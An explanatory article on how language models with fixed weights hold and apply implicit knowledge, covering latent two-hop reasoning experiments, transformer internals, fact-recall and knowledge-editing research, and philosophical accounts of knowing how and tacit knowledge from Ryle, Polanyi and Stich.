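# Implicit knowledge in language models with fixed weights, and how it differs from reasoning in words

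## The question, and the parts of a language model it turns on

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Training on a very large body of text sets its weights, also called parameters, which ordinarily stay fixed when the model is used. Such a model can answer questions about chemistry, history or law, so its weights must in some way hold knowledge. Much of this knowledge is implicit, meaning that it guides the model's answers even though the model neither states it nor uses it as a premise. Researchers disagree about how far a model can use such knowledge without working through it in words, either in its output or in some internal equivalent.

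*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) includes the question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" A model that writes out its steps will produce something like "Nikola Tesla died at 86, the element with atomic number 86 is radon, so the answer is radon." An experimenter can also require the model to answer immediately, without writing any steps. If the model still writes "radon", the number 86 appears nowhere in the text. Did the network compute 86 internally, or did it get to radon without it?

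Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it requires two facts joined by an unstated middle item, the bridge (here 86). Models have become much better at answering such questions immediately. With the best prompt format Greenblatt tried, GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of two-hop questions right, and the much newer Gemini 3 Pro got 60%.

### From text to the next token

The models in these experiments are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3) then revises the vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel, since every layer reads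 from it and adds to it but it does no processing itself. The vector contains hundreds of numbers in small models and can contain tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network (or MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. If $h_i^l$ stands for the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, then, in the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024),

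$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $a_i^l$ is the output of attention and $f_i^l$ the output of the feed-forward network. Because each layer adds its output to the sum, whatever layer 5 computes remains available to layer 50 unless some layer in between cancels it. The feed-forward networks hold about two-thirds of all the parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers.

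Attention consists of many heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which gives a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ for that position. To update position $i$, the head compares the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into proportions that add up to one, and the head mixes the values in those proportions. Leaving out a scaling constant:

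$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

In the Tesla question, a head at the last position could in this way fetch whatever the earlier layers had assembled at the position of "died". *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) derives from this design that the network's components can communicate across layers and positions only through the residual stream. So if the network computes 86 and uses it in a later layer, the residual stream vectors must contain the number in some form. This is why so many of the experiments on silent reasoning consist of reading or altering these vectors.

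After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A forward pass is one complete run from tokens to probabilities. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many dependent steps a forward pass can perform in sequence.

To produce more than one token, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes the picking as a collapse, because the final vector may represent several plausible next steps, or real doubt about which is right, but only one token reaches the text. That is true of the final vector, but the software also stores the keys and values of earlier tokens at each layer, and every later position can use them. It can store them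 because later tokens cannot change what the network computed at earlier positions.

Writing a token lets the model process an intermediate result again from the first layer. Suppose a representation of 86 forms at layer 60, but the model doesn't write the number. Only layers above 60 can use that representation, at that position or any later one. If the model instead writes "86", the next run takes the number in at the first layer, and every layer can work on it.

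### What stays fixed and what changes

"Fixed weights" means that the model's learned matrices do not change while it produces answers. The learned matrices are the embedding and unembedding matrices, the query, key, value and output matrices of every attention head, and the matrices of the feed-forward networks. The model uses the same matrices for every prompt and every token.

Everything else depends on the input. The activations, which are the vectors the network computes at each layer and position, are different for every text, and so are the stored keys and values. Researchers often call the proportions $A_{ij}$ "attention weights", but they are activations too. In the notation of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the size of the learned matrices depends on the dimensions of the model and its vocabulary, not on the length of the input. The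 table of attention proportions has $n$ rows and $n$ columns for an input of $n$ tokens, so it cannot be a parameter.

A model with fixed weights can still behave in many different ways. It can use a new fact that a user puts in the prompt, but that fact is held in the text and the activations, and the weights don't change. The same weights also produce both answers to the Tesla question. If a model gets the question right with written steps and wrong without them, the difference must come from how it used its weights.

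### Four places where the work can happen

When a model writes "radon" straight away, the answer alone does not show how the model produced it. If the training text included a trivia page that mentioned Tesla's age at death together with radon, the model could have learned the pair as one association and retrieved the answer in a single step, without using the number 86. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have met her name and "United States" in the same training text, or it may guess a country that is often the right answer. They therefore excluded test questions in which the opening name and the answer might have appeared together during training. Greenblatt guarded against guessing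 by choosing question templates with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%.

The network may also join the two facts during a forward pass. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They looked for features, which are components of the activations that a person can interpret, and found a group for Texas that linked the Dallas features to the output. When they suppressed the Texas group and activated California features instead, the model wrote "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin would not explain that result, but they found that kind of shortcut too, operating alongside the two-step route. Retrieval and combination can therefore both contribute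 to a single answer. By their own estimate, the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas case is good evidence that a model can combine facts without writing out the steps, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

A model can do extra computation at token positions whose text contains no reasoning. Experimenters test this by placing filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. The filler gives the network more positions at which to compute but no more layers. In Greenblatt's tests, it raised accuracy on two-hop questions from 46% to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 17% to 31% for Claude Opus 4. The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because users cannot switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt had to start the model's answer for it and count any response that included reasoning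 as wrong, and there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tried 17 kinds of filler, from number sequences to lists of animals, on 13 models. The tasks were multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting the variables in a piece of code. Many of the models improved, by up to 13 percentage points. But a gain from filler does not by itself show that a model did hidden work on the question. In one multiplication test on the model Qwen3-235B, the gain persisted even when the researchers blocked the filler positions from taking in anything that came before them. Computation at those positions could not have concerned the question, and they suggest that the filler may have helped by shifting attention or positions.

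Finally, the model can reason in writing, also known as chain of thought, where each intermediate result becomes text and then input. Asking for written steps both puts relevant content on the page and gives the model many more forward passes, so the text does not prove where the work took place. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, gives three rival explanations for why written steps help: the content of the steps, the path of the hidden activations, or the amount of serial computation. Wang favours the activations as the default hypothesis, but accepts that the written trace is a real part of the process on some tasks. Most studies let all three vary together, so a rise in accuracy alone does not favour any of them.

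A simpler division is common in the literature. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call reasoning explicit when the model first generates textual steps $y_{1:T}$ and then an answer $a$ that depends on them and on the input $x$. They call it implicit when hidden states $h_{1:L}$ take the place of the text:

$$a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{1:T}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, h_{1:L})$$

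Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. A transformer computes hidden states whatever it does, so the formula for implicit reasoning, read literally, also fits an answer that the network merely retrieved. Li and colleagues do require, in their text, that the model perform several steps of inference internally. The formula can't establish whether it did so in a given case, so an experiment has to.

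### Three separate claims

The statement that a language model "knows things without thinking in words" combines claims that need different evidence:

- Storage: the weights hold the knowledge, so that the model can produce it when someone asks for it directly.
- Silent application: the model can apply what the weights hold, and combine one piece with another, before it writes a word.
- Absence of anything word-like: while the model does this, nothing in its activations stands for a word and does the job that the written word would have done.

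A language model can store facts and still fail to combine them when it can't write out the steps. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) gave four language models additional training on 693 sets of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts in training and were tested on the combined question. The models recalled the individual facts perfectly. They mostly answered the combined question correctly when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer at once. In the two models for which the experimenters could measure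 probabilities, the correct city was hardly more probable than a city drawn at random from the other answers.

This failure depends on particular conditions. A model trained on the invented fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often answer immediately when asked who created Kevin's favourite programming language. It had learned who created Python during its original training. The experiment does show that a model can answer each separate question correctly and still be unable to combine the two facts without writing out its reasoning.

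A model can also apply knowledge silently through an intermediate step that is closely tied to a particular word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model combines two facts to answer "8", and the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers examined the intermediate layers with the Jacobian lens, a method that lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, averaged over many contexts. "Spider" was on the list. When they replaced the part of the activation linked to "spider" with the part linked to "ant" and left the rest unchanged, the model's answer changed to "6", which shows that the answer depended on the intermediate step.

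The same study also found contrary evidence. When a Claude model continues a passage with lines of a regular width, it has to track the length of the current line, and it breaks the line in about the right place. The researchers found no number words in the lens readings during this task, and exchanging counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When they asked the model for the line's length, number words appeared, and the same exchange changed its answer. This is roughly the kind of evidence needed to show that nothing word-like is involved, although the lens covers only single-token words and can miss a representation that does not line up with any of them.

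## What it means for knowledge to be implicit

English speakers say "a big red balloon" and find "a red big balloon" odd. They do not recite a rule about adjective order before they speak, and most of them could not state the rule if asked. People call such knowledge implicit either because speakers use it without stating it or because they cannot state it. These two meanings have to be distinguished for language models, because a model can usually state the facts it uses.

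### Knowing how and knowing that

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case, which is knowledge of a fact, from knowing how to do something, which is an ability. Much of the later discussion starts from this distinction. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) argued that no collection of facts amounts to an ability, and he opposed the view that an action is intelligent only because the person first considers some proposition about how to act.

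Ryle's example is a good chess player who teaches a poor one every rule, maxim and trick she can think of. The poor player may memorise and recite them all and still play badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to follow it. Another maxim would not help, since he would have to apply that one too. Conversely, many people argue well without having heard of formal logic.

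Ryle disliked the word "implicit". Some philosophers said that a skilful player who has never formulated a maxim still knows it "implicitly", and Ryle called this a shuffle. They assumed that skill must consist of knowing truths, while admitting that nobody can observe the player considering those truths. They also failed to explain why someone with this implicit knowledge could not still play stupidly. Ryle thought that a player shows knowledge of a rule by playing in accordance with it, and need not consult the rule as a separate step.

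Ryle thought that even knowledge of facts depends on know-how. Suppose I can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley as part of a list, but cannot use it to work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford when someone tells me how far Nettlebed is from Henley. He would say that I no longer really know the distance. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained on invented facts were in a similar position when they had to answer at once. They could recite each fact perfectly but could not combine two of them.

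### The regress argument

Ryle's main argument extends a short dialogue by Lewis Carroll, *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895). Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a conclusion from Euclid:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles therefore asks him to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C, has Achilles write it in his notebook, and still does not accept Z. They then add D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and after that E. Months later the notebook contains a thousand and one steps, and several million remain.

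Achilles goes wrong by treating the rule that leads from premises to conclusion as one more premise. Ryle applied the same point to intelligent action in general. His argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the person first considers, intelligently, a proposition about how to do it.
2. Considering a proposition is itself an act that people can do intelligently or stupidly. They can, for example, pick a maxim that does not fit the situation.
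3. By the first step, considering it intelligently requires considering a further proposition first.
4. The further proposition requires another, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.
5. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

Hertzberg (2023) restates the argument in *Acting Automatically* with the example of an instruction manual. To follow it, I need to know what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If that knowledge took the form of another manual, I would need a third manual to follow the second. Hertzberg concludes that people must be able to exercise at least some skills without following instructions.

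The regress argument shows only that at least some skills must be unguided, and a single one would be enough to stop the regress. Imagine a computer that stores all its knowledge as sentences and whose circuits can only write down "Q" when given "P" and "if P then Q". The circuits do not look up a rule for doing this, but every inference the machine makes appears in full as text, one line at a time. This machine is consistent with the regress argument, even though hardly any of its knowledge is implicit.

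The argument implies that a language model must apply at least some of its knowledge without words. However much a model writes before it answers, it produces each token through a forward pass, which gets from the text so far to the next token by arithmetic on vectors, without a further text about how to read the first one. Even if the network contained sentences, something would still have to act on them. The argument does not settle the empirical question of whether a forward pass can apply a great deal of chemistry or history in this way, or only about as much as the imaginary computer does in one step.

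### The intellectualist reply

Philosophers who think that knowing how is a kind of knowing that are called intellectualists. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson gave the best-known modern defence of the view in their paper "Knowing How" (2001). They take Ryle's regress to depend on two premises:

- Anyone who does something uses knowledge of how to do it.
- Anyone who uses knowledge that *p* contemplates the proposition that *p*.

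If knowing how to do something is knowing a proposition, the two premises together produce the regress. Doing anything requires contemplating a proposition. Contemplating is itself something one does, so it requires contemplating another proposition, and so on.

Stanley and Williamson reply that no single reading makes both premises true. The first holds only for intentional actions, because people digest food without knowing how. The second fails if contemplating means deliberately thinking about something. In an example they take from the philosopher Carl Ginet, a person who turns a doorknob uses her knowledge that turning it will open the door, without saying this to herself or dwelling on it. If contemplating can also be automatic, then it is no more an intentional action than digestion is, so the first premise does not apply to it and the regress does not start.

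On their account, a person knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride, and she knows this under a "practical mode of presentation". They add the last condition because someone could watch a cyclist, know that *that* is a way to ride, and still fall off at the first attempt. The theory depends heavily on this condition, which is hard to explain without mentioning the ability to ride, the very thing the theory was meant to explain.

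Snowdon's *Knowing How and Knowing That* also questions whether the two phrases pick out two types of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* defends Ryle against some of his modern readers. Ryle denied that intelligence requires internal acts of considering truths, and according to the supplement, restating the issue in terms of internal states of grasping propositions begs the question against him.

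In Ginet's example, which intellectualists themselves cite, a person uses a fact without stating it, aloud or inwardly. Intellectualists and their opponents disagree about what kind of knowledge she has, but that dispute matters little to the question of silent knowledge.

### Knowledge that people cannot report

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, summed up tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among thousands, but usually cannot say how they recognise it. Polanyi argued that they attend *from* the features *to* the face. They rely on the nose and eyes without focusing on them, so they can say little about them.

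Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, offered a narrower concept, the subdoxastic state, which is a psychological state that helps to produce a belief without being a belief itself. In one of Stich's examples, the psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a young woman, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but could not say why, and most could not point to any difference between the pictures. Something in them must have registered the size of the pupils, but it would be strange to say that they believed the pupils were larger.

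According to Stich, subdoxastic states lack two things that beliefs ordinarily have. The first is access, meaning that a normal, cooperative adult who believes something can say so when asked. The second is inferential integration, meaning that a belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce new ones. Stich illustrates the second with a linguist and an ordinary speaker who both believe that if *r*, a rule of grammar, is true, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The linguist also believes *r*, and will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. The ordinary speaker's language system contains *r*, but she draws no such conclusion. The stored rule helps her understand speech and judge whether sentences are grammatical, but it has little influence on anything else she thinks. To keep the example simple, Stich assumed that speakers store their grammar as a list of rules, though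 he suspected that they do not.

Stich allowed that states other than beliefs can take part in inference. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had argued that perception involves inference starting from the stimulation of the retina, and that retinal stimulations should therefore count as beliefs. Stich thought Harman was probably right about the inference but wrong to count the stimulations as beliefs. If states that are not beliefs can take part in inference, then showing that a system makes an inference does not show that it has anything like a stated premise.

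Information can also be accessible to a person without being integrated with her other beliefs. A later discussion with the same title as Stich's, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a person who would judge that *r* is true if the question came up, but who does not connect it with what she believes about Chomsky. The unconscious beliefs of psychoanalytic theory, if there are any, would be the reverse case. They are supposed to affect many of a person's thoughts and actions while something prevents the person from reporting them.

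### When a representation is explicit

All these definitions depend on what a person does or says. Another approach is to look at the form information takes inside the system. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed in 1990 that information is more explicit the less computation a system needs to extract it. "5" and "the fifth root of 3125" both refer to the number five, but most people have to calculate to get it from the second. Someone who has memorised the powers of 5 needs almost no calculation, so the same expression can be more explicit for one system than for another. *Explicitness with psychological ground* contrasts what Kirsh called the structural and process views, and defends a position between them that keeps a requirement on structure but treats explicitness as a matter of degree.

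Kirsh's measure fits transformers well. A fact held in the weights is implicit until a forward pass processes it. If a vector in the residual stream then holds the number 86 in a form that the next layer can read with one matrix multiplication, the number is explicit for that layer, whether or not the model ever writes it. The model as a whole may still be unable to report the number. Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* makes the same distinction for people. The visual system processes much information that can never become conscious, so a representation can be explicit *in* a system without the system explicitly knowing what it represents.

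In *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, Dienes and Perner (1998) divide explicitness into grades. They start from ordinary speech, where calling a man a bachelor conveys that he is unmarried but leaves this implicit. Similarly, they count a fact as explicitly represented if some internal state has the function of indicating just that fact. Other facts that must hold for the person to know that fact remain implicit.

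Dienes and Perner's simplest case is a game in which a player sees an animal and calls out "cat" or "dog". The word makes explicit only the property of being a cat, and the situation makes clear that *this* animal is the cat. A player who represents "this is a cat" has made that link explicit as well. She can go further and represent it as a fact that is true now. At the highest grade of explicitness, she also represents that she knows it. Dienes and Perner use the lowest grade to explain subliminal perception. When experimenters flash the word "butter" too briefly for people to notice, those people become more likely to say "butter" when asked to name a milk product. They do not say it when asked which word just appeared because, on this theory, they have no representation of any word having appeared.

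The "spider" step in Anthropic's experiment may be closer to this lowest grade than to a sentence. Swapping "spider" for "ant" showed that part of the activation carried information about which animal it was, but it did not show that anything in the network represented the complete statement that the animal that spins webs is a spider.

Paul Smolensky applied the distinction to neural networks in "On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism" (1988). He described two ways people use knowledge. The *conscious rule interpreter* follows instructions stated in language, one after another, as a beginner follows a recipe. The *intuitive processor* handles perception, fluent speech and most skilled performance. Its knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between simple units, and Smolensky held that no description in everyday concepts could capture it both completely and exactly. The rule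 interpreter runs on top of the intuitive processor, since a person needs ordinary fluency in a language to read an instruction and carry it out. Ryle's regress therefore stops at the intuitive processor. A language model that writes out its steps is in some ways like the rule interpreter, and its forward pass is like the intuitive processor, although the comparison gives no reason to call the written steps conscious.

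### Three tests

From these definitions one can derive three separate tests for whether a piece of information that guides behaviour is implicit:

- Unstated: does the system use the information without stating it at the time?
- Unreportable: is the system unable to state it when asked?
- Confined: can the information serve only one task, or a narrow group of related tasks?

Ryle's and Ginet's examples concern the first test, Polanyi's the second, and Stich's subdoxastic states have to pass both the second and the third. The results differ from case to case:

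| Case | Unstated? | Unreportable? | Confined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speaker's grammar | Yes | Yes, for most rules | Largely |
| Cyclist's balance | Yes | Yes, for most riders | Yes |
| Giant lookup table | Yes | Apparently not | Yes, entry by entry |
| Language model completing a fact | Yes | Usually not | Often not |

A native speaker's knowledge of grammar is implicit on all three counts. If she learns to state a rule in a linguistics course, she gains a belief about the rule in addition to whatever she was already using to speak.

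The cyclist is Polanyi's example. A rider who starts to tip over steers into the fall, and the turn pushes her upright again. For an angle of lean $\theta$ and a speed $v$, the radius $r$ of the turn that balances her satisfies

$$\frac{1}{r} = \frac{g \tan\theta}{v^2}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed she needs a curve only a quarter as tight. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and Polanyi pointed out that learning it would not help them to ride. Nor can a rider use her sense of balance to solve the corresponding problem in a physics exam.

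The cyclist may not have this information at all. Planets move in accordance with equations without storing them. Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program that a rival program's designer criticised because it "thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in the program represented such a goal. Before applying any of the tests, one needs some reason, beyond a good fit between the behaviour and a formula, to think that the information is in the system and affects what it does.

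Ned Block's giant lookup table, from "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), is the hardest case of this problem. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length, say an hour, all written down in advance by programmers. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with what the two parties have typed so far and prints the next line. For an hour it would pass as an intelligent person. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies is that of the programmers.

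If someone asks this machine for the capital of France, it prints "Paris". If someone asks which river runs through the capital, it prints "the Seine" without looking up the statement that Paris is the capital. Each reply comes from its own entry, and one could erase the entry for the capital without affecting the entry for the river. The machine seems able to report the fact and use it in many ways, even though no stored item does both. Conversation alone therefore cannot settle the second and third tests. One has to find out whether the same stored information is responsible for both the report and the other uses.

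A language model cannot be a table of this kind for everything it can discuss. If each word in a 200-word conversation had only ten sensible continuations, there would be $10^{200}$ possible conversations. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, and GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. A model of any feasible size therefore has to use the same parameters for many conversations. It could still store some answers as separate associations, such as a direct link from Tesla's age at death to radon, so this does not show that it reuses any particular fact.

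Suppose a model completes "The element with atomic number 86 is" with "radon". The prompt does not contain the answer and the model writes no premise before giving it, so the information is unstated when the model uses it. But a capable model can also report the fact. It will answer 86 when asked for radon's atomic number, and it can correct someone who says 85, write a quiz question about radon or use the number in a sum. In these respects the fact is more like the linguist's belief about a rule than the ordinary speaker's grammar. The model ordinarily cannot report how its weights and activations produced the answer, just as a person cannot report which neurons were active when she remembered a name.

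The results for the second and third tests need some qualification. Balesni and colleagues found with invented facts that a model may be able to combine one fact with another only if it can write out the steps, so a model can sometimes use the same fact for far more purposes when it writes out its reasoning.

A correct report may also draw on something other than what guided the behaviour. Stich noticed this problem in Hess's experiment. If someone had asked the men about the woman's pupils, some might have looked again and noticed that the pupils were larger, but Stich thought the question would then have produced a new belief rather than revealed one they already had. In the line-length experiment on Claude, exchanging the counts changed the length the model stated but not its line breaks, so its report relied on information at least partly separate from what it used to break the line.

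## How fixed weights hold facts, and what a running model can add to them

A model that completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" has to get the sport from its weights, since the prompt does not contain it. Most research on this kind of recall describes three steps. Early layers combine the tokens of the name, the next layers add information about the person, and attention heads in later layers select the fact needed to complete the sentence.

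### The recall of one fact

Researchers at Google DeepMind examined these steps in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, using the names of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. The names make a good test because a single token rarely identifies anyone. Many people are named Michael or Jordan, so the network has to respond to both names together to identify Michael Jordan.

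In the first two layers, attention heads join the names by bringing information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". For athletes with two-token names, the researchers could replace this stage with the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname, with a modest loss of accuracy. The result represents the name but contains little information about the athlete's sport.

The feed-forward networks of the next five layers add the sport. By layer 6, a linear classifier could read it from the vector at "Jordan" with about 90% accuracy. Attention heads in later layers then copy the sport from "Jordan" to the output at "of", the last word of the prompt. One head in layer 16 does much of the copying. When the researchers replaced everything from that layer onwards with a fixed classifier built from the head's weights, the shortened model still got 98% of the athletes right.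 The full model scored 100% only because the researchers had kept just the athletes for whom it gave the correct sport more than half of the probability. With three sports to choose from, a few of those may have been lucky guesses.

The network retrieves the athlete's sport before the text makes it relevant. When the researchers supplied only the athlete's name, the classifier could still read the sport with little loss of accuracy. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* suggests that early retrieval helps because, at "Jordan", the network has no information about how the sentence will continue. Retrieving many facts about the person at once, such as basketball and Chicago, lets later positions use whichever are relevant.

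*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) found much the same pattern in a broader test, using about 1,200 facts of many kinds for each of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. Blocking the last position of the prompt from attending to the subject (here, the name) over a window of layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60% in the middle and upper layers. Blocking its attention to the other words, which give the question about the subject, cut the probability by 35–45%, at earlier layers. Information about the question therefore reaches the last position before the subject's attributes do.

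Geva and colleagues also converted the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of words. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. When they switched off the early feed-forward networks, far fewer of the top words did.

Not every fact follows this route. Geva and colleagues saw attention heads extract the answer in about 70% of cases. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes some heads that respond mainly to the subject, others that respond mainly to the relation (such as "plays the sport of") and others that respond to both. The model produces the right answer because the outputs of several heads that support it add up. Some heads also extract an attribute other than the one requested. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024)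 reports that feed-forward layers also play a large part in extracting the answer in some multilingual models. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the range of answers a relation allows predicts how concentrated the relation's features are in single heads.

### Feed-forward layers as keys and values

Many researchers describe the feed-forward networks as a memory of keys and values. The reading comes straight from the formula. Leaving out some constants, a feed-forward network turns the vector $h$ at one position into

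$$f(h) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}h) = \sum_{m} \sigma(k_m \cdot h)\, v_m$$

where $k_m$ is row $m$ of the matrix $W_{in}$, $v_m$ is column $m$ of $W_{out}$, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. Each $k_m$ acts as a key. If $h$ matches it well, the product $k_m \cdot h$ is large, and the network adds a large amount of the corresponding value $v_m$ to the residual stream. These keys and values are fixed parameters, unlike those in attention.

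Suppose a unit's key gives 1 for the first name Michael and 1 for the surname Jordan, a constant subtracts 1 from the total, and $\sigma$ turns negative numbers into zero. For Michael Jordan, the unit gives $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ and adds its value, which might point towards basketball. For Michael Smith, it gives $1 - 1 = 0$ and adds nothing. In a real model, many units respond to each name, and each unit responds to many names, so there isn't a separate unit for each athlete. In Pythia, the lookup also takes several layers.

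On this reading, the same multiplication both retrieves and applies the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. The network does not first find a sentence stating the fact and then draw a conclusion from it. This is close to Ryle's view of how a skilled player uses a rule.

In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by directly calculating weights for feed-forward networks that map given keys to given values. One-layer transformers learned to use these networks and recalled more than 99% of the facts. In a related test with trained fact-storing networks, they swapped one network for another that held different facts, and the transformer immediately produced the new ones. But they had to remove the residual connections, among other changes, so that information could not bypass the store. The experiment shows that a feed-forward network can serve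 as a replaceable store of facts, but not that a large model trained on ordinary text organises its facts so neatly.

### Tracing facts and editing them

In 2022, many researchers hoped to find where a model stored each fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of patching, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They added noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Restoring the outputs of feed-forward networks in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, had a large effect.

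They then changed facts by editing one of those networks. They treated the whole pattern of active units, $k = \sigma(W_{in}h)$, as the key and the output $W_{out}k$ as the value. To give the key $k_*$ for "Eiffel Tower" a new value $v_*$ that makes the model place it in Rome, they replaced $W_{out}$ with

$$W_{out}' = W_{out} + \frac{(v_* - W_{out}k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

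where $C$ records how the keys usually vary together. Multiplying $W_{out}'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The factor $C^{-1}$ keeps the change to other common keys small. The edited model would then treat the tower as being in Rome in a range of differently worded prompts.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) found that the strength of the tracing effect for a fact was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little. A successful edit therefore does not show that the original fact was stored at the edited spot, because the edit may add a new signal that overrides the old one. Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, a teaching page from the laboratory of one of the original researchers, reports the further criticism that local edits can leave a change incomplete or alter things they should not.

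Later work suggests that most facts have no single location. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process a name before the model could give the right answer. For example, with the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they gave the other layers activations from the same prompt with Bill Gates's name instead, and checked whether the model still wrote "German" rather than "English". They tested 2,000 facts in each of two 8-billion-parameter models.

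Most facts needed several layers, which were often not adjacent. In the Qwen model, 79% of the routes skipped at least one layer. In more than 80% of cases in both models, Hochman and colleagues also found a second route, usually deeper and longer, that produced the same answer. They suggest that this explains the result of Hase's group, because an edit can succeed at any step the route needs, wherever the information came from. They found the second routes by intervening in the network, and say it is unclear whether the models use them in normal operation.

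### How much the weights can hold

Researchers can measure how much information a network holds in total, even if a fact has no fixed location. They usually measure it in bits. One bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun at random, so a model could not work out one from another. With 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and two pronouns, the information in one biography, leaving out the name, is

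$$\log_2(67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263 \times 2) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

They varied the number of people, up to 20 million, and used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum information it must hold. The models levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of size and shape, when training presented each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 presentations, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 100 presentations, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when seven-eighths of the training text was "junk". Putting a marker in front of the useful text reduced that loss to a factor of two.

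Models without feed-forward layers also stored nearly 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 presentations. So a transformer can store facts in its attention parameters when it has no feed-forward layers, although feed-forward networks hold most of the facts in the recall studies.

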